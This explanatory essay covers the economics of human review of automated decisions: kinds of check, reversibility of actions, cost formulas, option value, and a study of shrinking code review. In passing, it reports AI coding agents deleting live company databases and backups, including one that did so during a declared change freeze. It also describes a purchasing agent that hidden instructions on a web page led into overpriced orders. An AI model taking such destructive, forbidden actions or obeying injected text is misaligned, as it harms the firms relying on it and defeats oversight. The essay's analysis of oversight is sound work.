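# Cost pressure and the removal of human review from high-stakes decisions

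## What human review does, and which decisions cannot be undone

Human review is a step in which a person can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. Banks, insurers, online platforms and government offices use it for decisions that can do serious harm, such as releasing a large payment, refusing a medical claim or handing a locked account to someone who claims to own it. Software can now make many of these decisions alone. It works faster than a person and costs less per case, so any organisation that employs reviewers has an ongoing reason to employ fewer.

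Whoever controls the email address on an online account can usually take over the account, because most services send password resets to that address. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from a nonprofit security foundation, describes how a service should handle a request to change the address when the account has only a password. The service checks that the user has a valid login session and asks for the new address and the current password. It then stores the new address as a pending change and sends a message to both the old and new addresses. The change takes effect only after someone confirms it from both. If the account also has a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, the old address gets a notice instead of a confirmation request, with a link for reporting anything unexpected.

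No employee takes part in that sequence, but one may step in when it fails because the user has forgotten the password, lost the phone and stopped reading the old mailbox. The US standards agency NIST calls the process of regaining access account recovery. Its guidelines allow a service to offer a support agent as one way to recover an account if it has analysed the risk, and they allow for long waits. They also require the service to notify the owner and explain how to report a recovery the owner did not request. The agent has to judge whether the caller is an owner who has lost access or a thief telling the same story. In 2026 an AI-assisted tool was handling such requests for Instagram when, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a software fault let strangers receive password reset links for accounts they did not own.

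### Four places for a person to stand

Someone could check the email change at four points. With approval, the change waits until an agent agrees to it. With monitoring, changes go through automatically while an analyst watches and can halt one or all of them. With sampling, a supervisor checks a few hundred completed changes the following week for bad ones. With appeal, somebody reopens the case after the owner complains of being locked out.

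Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a "gate" and a veto window, in which the machine acts unless someone objects in time, a "switch". Understaffing a gate creates a queue that customers complain about, while understaffing a switch lets through actions that nobody has looked at, and for a while nobody complains. An organisation short of money will therefore notice an understaffed gate much sooner than an understaffed switch.

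Monitoring also fails when a system acts faster than a person can intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. Even with enough time, the analyst must be able to tell a bad action from a merely unusual one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises this difficulty about software agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. When monitoring does work, it can help correct the system as well as the individual case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading from a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern, so that someone responsible for the whole system can deal with it.

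Sampling comes too late to save an account that has already been stolen, but it can expose a trick that thieves are using and so protect other owners. Baum and Laux make an exception for work held back in batches. If the service holds the day's changes until a reviewer has looked through them, the check is still in time, however many hours it takes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied people who periodically reviewed an AI system in a task less critical than those that most oversight research covers. Checking after the fact seems best suited to tasks of that kind.

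An appeal requires the person harmed to notice the loss, find the right form and have the patience to finish it. The firm also needs records of what its system did, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accordingly ties the ability to contest a decision to audit logs rather than to the controls that block bad actions. Appeals miss errors that benefit the person who made the request, such as an insurance claim paid by mistake, because that person has no reason to appeal.

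Of the four, only approval always meets the definition of human review given above. Monitoring meets it when the person acts quickly enough. Sampling and appeal can improve the system or repair the harm, but they do not stop the current decision. Ordinary usage is looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for example, defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A firm that replaces approval with weekly sampling can therefore still accurately say that its process has human oversight, even though the individual customer has lost the most important protection.

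### High stakes and the way back

The value of a late check depends on what the action does before the check happens. The stakes of a decision are the size of the harm that a wrong one does to whoever bears it, so a $900 transfer can be a small amount to a company and a month's rent to a tenant. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm, or if undoing it would take far more money or effort than preventing it. Stakes and irreversibility vary separately. Nobody can unread a misspelt announcement, but the mistake hardly matters. A large payment to the wrong supplier is alarming, but the supplier may return it the next morning.

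*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents, applies a similar test, under which an action is irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions more finely, into five classes:

- no effect on anything outside;
- restorable, where the agent can put things back exactly as they were;
- compensable, where a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost;
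- hard to recover, where the repair needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort;
- irreversible.

Exact restoration in their scheme requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the party doing the repair can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the email address example, the last condition fails if a thief has spent the night reading the owner's private messages. A service that kept a record could put the old address back in a second, but most of the harm would remain.

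People disagree about where actions fall on such a scale. Sufi, with suggestions from an AI system, rated 148 software tools that already carried draft labels. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others classed the tool's actions as harder to undo. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. One coauthor's ratings cannot settle which labels are right, but they suggest that a firm has some freedom in deciding what it calls reversible.

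A card payment is relatively easy to undo. Sonbuchner (2021), in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, explains the US rules. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised credit card charges. When a customer reports an error in a debit card purchase, the bank generally has ten business days to resolve it, or up to 90 calendar days if it credits the account while it investigates, and the bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. The customer usually recovers nearly all the money. Somebody still loses money, since a shop may already have sent the goods to a thief, but the parties can dispute that loss later.

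An instant bank transfer is harder to reverse. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) designed FedNow, its instant payment service, to settle each payment in real time at any hour of any day. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reported that the Fed acknowledged such irrevocable payments pose a challenge for the industry. It added that US federal law did not entitle people to a refund if a scammer had tricked them into sending a payment. The payments industry calls this kind of fraud an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

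Even so, money sent in an irrevocable payment can sometimes be recovered. If the victim reports a bank transfer quickly, the receiving bank may be able to freeze the funds before the thief moves them on, but noticing a few hours later can be enough to lose the money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 3,574 domestic cases in its freezing process in 2025, with losses of $833 million. It listed $507 million of that, about 61%, as frozen, though freezing the money does not by itself return it to the victim.

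Whether a deleted database can be recovered depends almost entirely on its backups. In April 2026 an AI coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. The same command destroyed the backups. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder complained that the hosting company, Railway, kept them on the same storage volume and asked for no confirmation before wiping it. The loss looked permanent until Railway's chief executive stepped in and helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion moved from irreversible to hard to recover because of help from an outsider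 whom PocketOS could not command.

Restoring a sound backup can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a colleague had since edited, they erased the colleague's edits in all eight tests. To avoid this, they had to compare the versions or leave the file alone.

A denied medical treatment is the hardest case to place on the scale, because the harm comes from something that does not happen. An insurer can reverse a refusal and pay in full. For a patient who borrowed money and had the treatment anyway, that is close to complete repair. For a patient who went without, payment cannot restore their condition on the day of the refusal. After a delayed knee operation, the lasting harm may be a bad winter, but with a fast-growing tumour, treatment may no longer work. The same refusal can therefore be compensable for one patient and irreversible for another, and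 an insurer that looks only at the price of the treatment cannot tell which.

An appeal may be enough protection for the card payment, but for the instant transfer and the tumour, a person has to act beforehand or very soon after. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends mixing the kinds of check on this basis, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting a vulnerable person. Where to set the threshold for approval remains an open problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that people click through approval requests mechanically when there are too many, and that with too few, the request comes after the irreversible step.

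### How review disappears in stages

An organisation can remove human review without deciding to abolish it. If ten people handle 1,200 account recovery requests in an eight-hour day, each request gets four minutes. If the firm lays off five of them and allows no backlog, each request gets two. The same happens if the firm keeps all ten and requests double, which is easier to overlook because no one has lost a job.

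Every request still needs a signature, and Baum and Laux would still class that signature as a gate, however routine it has become, but the reviewer can do much less in the time available. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval of every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Hurried reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

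In the next stage, a person reviews only the exceptions. Software scores the 1,200 requests, releases those it rates as safe and sends perhaps 60 to a reviewer. This can improve review, because a single reviewer now has eight minutes for each case, twice what the original ten had, and spends them on the cases most likely to be fraudulent. But nobody sees the other 1,140. If thieves learn what the software rates as safe, their requests are released with the rest, and the reviewer's record on the 60 doesn't get any worse.

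At the last stage, no employee looks at any request before it takes effect. People may still set rules in advance, but the rules work only as well as the mechanism that enforces them. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes. If appeals also remain, the first person to examine a decision is the person it harmed.

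Some firms may hand review to the customer instead. AI agents commonly ask users to approve their actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that this makes it harder to distinguish the user from the overseer. A confirmation button can stop a mistake, but it also shifts the work of checking, and perhaps the blame, to customers, whom the firm does not pay.

### What a check costs, and who pays for its absence

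Four terms describe the firm's choice at each of these stages. The *review cost* is what the firm loses by making one check, which includes wages, delay and correct actions wrongly stopped. IDPro, a professional body for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the backup codes and the registered devices loses the account permanently. A check this strict keeps out thieves, but it also locks out some rightful owners.

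The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or fraudulent actions that a reviewer stops. If a hundred thieves ask for an email change and the support staff turn away seventy, the catch rate is 70%. A reviewer with a low catch rate may not be worth the review cost, even when the stakes are high.

The *loss share* is the fraction of the harm from a wrong action that falls on the firm that chose how to check it. When a thief takes over an account, the platform may spend an hour of staff time fixing the problem, while the owner loses years of photographs or a shop's only way to reach its customers. The platform's loss share is then small. The owner's loss is an *externality*, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. A firm can know exactly how much harm its system does and still find a human reviewer too expensive, because other people bear most of that harm.

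The economics of human review therefore comes down to three questions. The first is who benefits when a firm cuts a reviewer's job. The firm may keep the savings as profit, or customers may benefit from lower prices and faster service. The second is who bears the loss when a wrong action goes through. A standard legal argument would assign it to the *least-cost avoider*, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, which is often the firm and sometimes the customer. The third is what makes firms keep review when they calculate that dropping it would save money, whether competition, insurance, liability or a statute. Where nothing does, the likely result is *unverified deployment*, in which a firm uses a machine for a task because the machine is cheap, although checking its work costs more than the firm will spend.

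## When a firm finds it worth paying for review

Suppose a firm sends every account recovery request to a support agent, who costs $60 an hour and spends four minutes on each, so one check costs $4. One request in 1,000 comes from a thief, a successful theft does $20,000 of harm, and agents stop 60% of the thieves. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Without review, the average request carries an expected loss of $20, which is the one-in-1,000 chance of fraud multiplied by $20,000. Agents prevent 60% of that, or $12. The check costs $4, so it leaves the firm and its customers, taken together, $8 better off per request. Review pays for society when

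catch rate × error probability × loss > review cost.

The firm does a different sum if part of the loss falls on other people. For the firm, review pays only when

loss share × catch rate × error probability × loss > review cost.

In the example, the firm breaks even when it bears one third of the loss, because a third of the $12 fraud loss per request equals the $4 cost of review. A firm that bears less than that saves money by dropping the check. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss and handles 1,200 requests a day would save $4,800 a day in wages and lose $1,440 more to fraud, a gain of $3,360. Its customers would lose another $12,960, so society would be $9,600 a day worse off.

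Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, exceeds the cost of review. Because that loss varies between items, no single confidence threshold suits everything on a page. A firm may sensibly accept a product description read with 98% confidence but send an account number read with the same confidence to a person.

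The same rule can justify having no review. If better fraud detection earlier in the process meant that only one request in 5,000 came from a thief, the $4 check would prevent an average of only $2.40 of loss. Below about one in 3,000, the check costs more than it saves, even for a firm that bears the whole loss. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found this pattern in a case study of environmental monitoring. When a missed case cost little, a system that sent some cases to people cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 in the study's units). As the cost of a miss rose from the same as a human check to 500 times as much, the share of cases worth sending to a person rose from 1.7% to 44%, where it levelled off.

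### Delay and refused customers

Wages are only part of the review cost. Suppose the wait drives away some customers, costing the firm an average of 50 cents a request. Suppose also that agents wrongly refuse one rightful owner in 200, and that each refusal costs the firm $300 in lost business, an average of $1.50 a request. These losses bring the review cost to $6 a request and raise the break-even loss share from a third to a half.

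Refused owners also bear losses that the firm does not pay for. If each refusal costs the owner $900 in addition to the $300 it costs the firm, the full cost to society rises by $4.50 to $10.50 per request. The check prevents $12 of fraud per request, so it is only just worth having.

If stricter agents refuse one owner in 100 and catch no more thieves, review costs the firm $7.50 and society $16.50. A firm that had to pay for all the fraud would still keep the check, because $12 is more than $7.50. But $12 is less than $16.50, so the check does more harm than good. Externalities can therefore produce too much review as well as too little, since a firm that escapes the cost of wrong refusals will tend to check too strictly, while one that escapes the cost of fraud will check too little.

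A firm needs records of both kinds of mistake to do this calculation. Lonkar proposes separate counts of the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the cases they pass on unresolved. Many fraud teams would find the needless changes hardest to count, since a refused customer may simply leave.

### How much to leave to the machine

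So far each request has been separate, but a software agent's errors can build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page once would probably have placed one bad order.

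The book offers a simple model of this. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the review cost, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action taken in isolation. A further number, β, measures how much that harm grows as more of the surrounding actions also go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where c(1 − a) is the spending on review and the rest is the expected harm.

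If β is zero, errors do not spread, and the firm should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it does not. If β is positive, each increase in autonomy does more harm than the one before. The firm should keep raising a until the review cost it saves, c, equals the harm it adds, h + 2βha. Solving for a gives

best a = (c − h) / (2βh).

A result below 0 means the firm should review everything, and a result above 1 means it should review nothing. With c = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5, the answer is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, so the firm reviews about a fifth of the actions. (The book describes this harm as a third of the review cost. An exact third would give 0.67, and review of a third of the actions.)

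If the firm bears only half the harm, it puts 0.15 into the formula where society would put 0.3. The result is 1.89, so the firm reviews nothing. It stops all review as soon as its share of the loss falls below five sixths. The table also applies the formula to two more harmful kinds of action, keeping the review cost at 1 and β at 1.5.

| Harm per unreviewed action | Reviewed if the firm bears all the harm | Reviewed if it bears half | Reviewed if it bears a tenth |
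|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The top row matters least, because the total cost per action rises by only about 3%, from 0.73 to 0.75, when the firm drops its last reviews. In the bottom row, the firm bears a tenth of the harm. Ending review halves its own cost, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the total cost from 1 to 5.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a working system, as the book acknowledges, so the model is useful for showing how they relate, not for its exact percentages. It also assumes that reviewers are perfect, so a reviewed action costs c and does no harm. If reviewers catch only 60% of the harm, a reviewed action still does 0.4h, and the numerator of the formula becomes c − 0.6h. In the 0.3 example, the best share to review then drops from 22% to about 9%, because the firm pays the same for review that prevents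 less harm.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* reports a similar effect. When its simulated reviewers were right 70% of the time, a policy that accounted for their errors sent them 36.8% of cases, while one that assumed perfect reviewers sent 44%. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in businesses, the agents had to reach a fixed level of reliability, and lowering the assumed success of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. Weak reviewers make a fixed level of reliability harder to reach, whereas a firm that only minimises cost uses weak reviewers less. Reviewers can also get worse as their load rises. In a simulation with an assumed rate of tiring, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found that the fewest dangerous actions got through when people saw 64% to 72% of actions rather than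 all of them.

The book also suggests a ceiling on the whole budget for controlling agents. It borrows Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on information security, that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the account recovery example, the ceiling would be $7.40 per request for a firm that bears the whole loss. For a firm that bears a tenth of it, the ceiling would be 74 cents, which buys 44 seconds of an agent's time. But the result depends on assumptions about how protection improves as spending rises, and an all-or-nothing check may not meet them. For example, a check that prevents $12 of a $20 loss is worth buying at $10, even though that exceeds the $7.40 ceiling.

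### The value of waiting

The review rule compares what happens if the firm acts with what happens if a reviewer stops it. When the action is irreversible, another option is to wait and find out more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of waiting before developing land. Building in a valley this year permanently rules out preserving it, while waiting leaves both options open next year.

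Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. At the start of the second period, the owner learns whether development or preservation is worth more. An owner who has waited can then choose the better of the two. An analyst who ignores this will simply pick the one with the higher average value. Waiting to choose is worth at least as much on average, and the difference is the option value. This holds even if the owner does not dislike risk. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

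Economists of business investment reached a similar result. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86 to the firm, compared with having to build now or never.

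Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in a 1994 book, and Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the environmental one. Traeger (2014) distinguishes the two in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The environmental measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving once learning is possible. Under both measures, waiting has value only if the action is hard to undo and the delay brings information.

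Both conditions matter for a payment. Say a bank receives an instruction to send $20,000 by instant transfer, with a 0.4% chance that it comes from a thief and the money will be lost. If the instruction is genuine, sending the money today is worth $100 to the customer and sending it tomorrow is worth $90. Sending it now has an expected value of about $20, so a bank that had to decide now or never would send it. If a phone call during the wait would establish whether the customer gave the instruction, waiting is worth about $90 before the cost of the call. If nobody makes the call, waiting is worth only about $10, less than sending the money at once. And if the bank could recall the payment later for $50, it should send the money immediately and recall it in the rare case of theft.

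A firm should not count this benefit twice. If it measures the catch rate of agents who can hold a request and phone the owner, the $12 in the earlier example already includes the value of what they learn by waiting. The $12 leaves out that value if the firm measures agents who must decide on the spot.

Abolishing review can be hard to reverse. Pindyck notes that the costs of hiring, training and firing make investment in new workers partly irreversible. A firm that dismisses an experienced team before it knows how often its new software fails gives up a chance to find out at little expense. The same costs give a firm without reviewers a reason to delay hiring them.

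### Losses too rare to measure

A firm needs an error probability and a loss for all these calculations, but it usually knows neither for the worst errors. A record with no errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. According to Lonkar, a firm that examines n independent cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 2,995 cases without an error.

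In the account recovery example, review stops being worthwhile for society when fraud falls below about one in 3,000 requests. By the same formula, a firm would need about 9,000 clean requests to show that its rate was below that. A service with 1,200 requests a day receives that many in eight days, although it may take weeks longer to learn which ones were fraudulent. A small service with 20 a day would need 15 months. To show that an error happens less than once in 100,000 actions, a firm would need about 300,000 clean actions, which would take 300 years for a company that makes 1,000 changes a year to its live software.

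Dependence between cases makes matters worse. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent trials, because software that reads one correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. Fraud cases are also linked, because a thief who finds a trick that works will use it again. A year with little fraud may mean only that nobody has found such a trick yet.

The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the last one costs $5 million, the average error costs about $6,000. A firm that has recorded 100 errors has roughly a 90% chance of having seen no large one, in which case it will estimate the average at $1,000. Most firms with that many recorded errors will therefore buy too little review, and the few that have just had a large error may buy too much.

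Managers therefore have some freedom to choose the figure used in the rule. After 3,000 requests with no known fraud, a firm could put the fraud rate at zero and drop the $4 check, or it could use the upper limit of one in 1,000, at which each check prevents $12 of loss on average. The records are consistent with both rates. The wages saved by dropping the check, however, show up in the next month's accounts. Lonkar recommends using money estimates only where evidence supports them and otherwise reporting how often errors of each severity occur, which at least makes the uncertainty visible.

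### Reviewing only the risky cases

A firm can usually review some decisions and skip the rest. In the example of 1,200 daily requests, which include 1.2 thefts on average, software might pick out the 60 riskiest. If those 60 contain 80% of the thefts, reviewing one of them prevents $192 of loss on average, while reviewing one of the other 1,140 prevents about $2.50, less than the $4 the review costs.

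Checking all 1,200 cases gives society a net benefit of $9,600 a day. Checking only the 60 risky ones prevents somewhat less fraud but costs $240 instead of $4,800, so the net benefit rises to $11,280. The break-even loss share for the risky cases is about 2%, so the firm that bears a tenth of the loss, and would have abolished universal review, now has a reason to keep reviewers for these 60. When a firm's loss share is small, selecting cases well may do more to preserve human review than arguing for its value to customers.

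The best large trial of a related idea comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two and also helped them spot cancers. The AI-supported readings found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% in the usual group, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, the reading workload fell by 44.2%. Since the AI did both jobs, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from choosing which scans got a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial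 is better evidence for moving reviewers' time towards risky cases than for leaving the safe ones to a machine.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested letting an AI decide the cases it was confident about. In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements with help from GPT-4o. People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, and a second experiment broadly confirmed their predictions. People did worse than the AI on its confident cases because they trusted their own judgement too much. On the cases where the AI was most uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance.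 *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that, for checking AI-written sentences, combining human and AI ratings based on confidence worked better than using either alone.

That advantage may not last. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But their measure gives every mistake equal weight. Where mistakes differ in cost, the firm should rank cases by expected loss, not just by the chance of error. A $50 invoice with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of $2.50, while a $200,000 payment with a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of $200. A $4 check could not pay for itself on the invoice, but it would cost little compared with the expected loss on the payment.

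The firm still has to decide which answers need review, and answers given with high confidence can be wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, have experts grade a sample of outputs before launch and use the grades to set the score above which an answer can skip review. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores from an AI checker, either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of the tasks. Lonkar would add limits on critical errors and reviewer workload. If no threshold satisfies all the limits, the system should not run without review, and the firm should not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

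Thieves may still learn what the software rates as safe. If all 1.2 daily thefts shifted to cases with that rating, reviewing 12 of those cases at random each day would include a theft only about once every 80 days, and the reviewer might miss it. Complaints from customers who had lost their accounts would probably reveal the problem first.

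## Why checking stays expensive while automation gets cheaper

A review step that is worth its cost today may not be in five years, because the costs of automation and checking change at different speeds. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that machine work keeps getting cheaper because computing does, while checking it still takes experienced people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine able to do most of what people can do.) As a result, firms use more machine work and are increasingly tempted to leave it unchecked.

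Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i,

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w·t / S.

K is the effective scale of computing, which combines computing power with the knowledge the machine can draw on. The wage is w, the delay before an error shows is t, and the stock of human experience is S. A firm automates the task if automating it costs less than the wage. It verifies the result if verification costs less than B, the most it will pay for a check. Verification here is broader than human review, since it includes checks made after a decision has taken effect.

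In the formula, t raises the cost of a check, even though a lawyer charges the same for an hour spent reading a contract whether its flaws emerge next week or in five years. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves the work stays responsible until the outcome is known and has to be paid for carrying that risk. The formula therefore probably overstates the cost of a check by someone who bears no responsibility for the result, such as a support agent on an hourly wage. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee results that a novice would have to wait for.

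The two tests divide tasks into four regions.

| Region | Cheaper to automate than the wage? | Verification within budget? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Code that a test can check in seconds |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | Code whose faults show up months later |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Setting a company's long-term strategy |

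Unverified deployment happens in the runaway risk zone. Growth in K moves tasks from the two lower regions to the upper two but does not change the cost of verification. A higher wage pushes tasks towards the runaway risk zone by making machines more attractive and checks more expensive.

### One task, step by step

For example, a change to billing software might have a rank of 0.6 and take a programmer an hour, at a wage of $60. When K is 0.005, making the change by machine costs $120, so the programmer does it. Once K reaches 0.05, the machine's cost falls to $12 and the firm automates the job.

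Billing errors take four weeks to show, and S is 20, so verification costs $60 × 4 / 20, or $12. We can calculate B with the review rule from the previous section. Suppose one unchecked change in 100 contains a serious error, each error does $20,000 of harm, a check catches 75% of errors, and the firm bears a tenth of the harm. On average, a check then prevents $150 of harm, including $15 that the firm would have borne, so B is $15. Because this is more than the $12 cost of the check, the firm pays for it, and the task falls in the safe industrial zone.

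Another tenfold rise in K cuts the machine's cost from $12 to $1.20. Verification still costs $12, so its share of the total rises from half to about nine tenths. Verification is worth as much to the firm as before, but a manager looking for savings will find almost nothing else to cut.

If S now falls to 12, verification costs $20, which is over budget, so the firm stops checking. The task is now in unverified deployment, even though a $20 check would still prevent $150 of harm. Skipping the check leaves the firm $5 better off per change and its customers $135 worse off.

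The firm switches abruptly when S drops below 16. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of one worker, who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The model also includes the cost of redoing a task when the worker finds an error, which Catalini and colleagues leave out. If the billing software's machine erred once in five changes, redoing the changes found to be wrong would add $9 to the average cost of a check. A firm that escapes the harm from errors can also avoid this repair cost by not checking.

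In the core model, a firm can automate whenever the machine costs less than the wage, whatever the machine's errors cost. But a firm that bore the full $200 of average harm from an unchecked change would rather pay $20 for the check. Deployment without checks therefore depends on firms bearing only a small share of the losses, as well as on cheap computing.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

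Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why people able to verify will become scarcer relative to the work. One is that people learn to judge work by doing it, and machines are taking over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn. In the model, experience grows with the time spent on routine work (T) and on deliberate practice such as simulations (P), while a fraction d of it fades each year. It settles at

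S = (T + P) / d.

If people spend 80% of their time on routine work and d is 4%, S settles at 20. If machines then take over 40% of that routine work and nobody adds practice, S falls towards 12, the level at which the firm had stopped checking its billing software. S would take about 17 years to fall below 16. People could hold it at 16 by spending 16% of their time on practice.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall came mainly where firms used AI to replace work rather than to assist it. This suggests that fewer juniors are being trained, but a shortage of experienced people in the 2040s is still a forecast.

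The other reason is that working experts' corrections become examples for training the next system, as when a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by a machine or an engineer rejects its code. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Experts as a group might gain by refusing to supply such examples, but each has a reason to accept payment for them, since a rival would probably supply the same knowledge.

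In the paper's formulas, the curse lowers the cost of automation, so machines take on more tasks and each expert has more to check. It does not make any one check more expensive, and it might make some cheaper. The paper lists audit trails and logs of unusual cases among the things that reduce the cost of verification.

### A formula for unchecked errors

The paper measures the resulting externality as

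X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

L is the amount of machine labour in use, and s is the share of it that people can afford to verify. τ (tau) is alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the machines' work matches what people intended. X is the amount of machine work that is both unchecked and not what people intended. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks sound until its errors show.

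Suppose machines make 1,000 changes a day, 95% of them are correct (τ = 0.95), and people can check 700. The number of unchecked errors, X, is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 15 a day. If the machines' output doubles and people can still check only 700 changes, the share checked, s, falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and X rises to 65. Unchecked errors more than quadruple because all the additional changes go unchecked.

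The formula counts every checked task as harmless, as if reviewers never missed an error, and it gives trivial and ruinous errors the same weight. The firm that deployed the machines also bears some of the harm, so strictly only the rest is an externality.

Alignment (τ) can also change in the model. It improves with the time people spend steering and checking machines (H) and declines with the gap (g) between the share of tasks machines can do cheaply and the share people can afford to verify. When g is positive, τ settles at H / (H + ηg), where η (eta) measures how quickly machines drift when nobody corrects them. With H at 0.2 and η at 1, τ settles at 0.8 if the gap is 0.05 and at 0.5 if the gap is 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not estimate η from data.

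### A company that doubled its output

The best test so far of whether checking keeps up with automation comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same over those months, a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

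Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. Some of that growth was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

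That happened because the company produced more than its reviewers could read, which fits the central claim that machine output grows faster than people's capacity to check it. It happened within a year, which is much too fast for a loss of junior training to be the cause.

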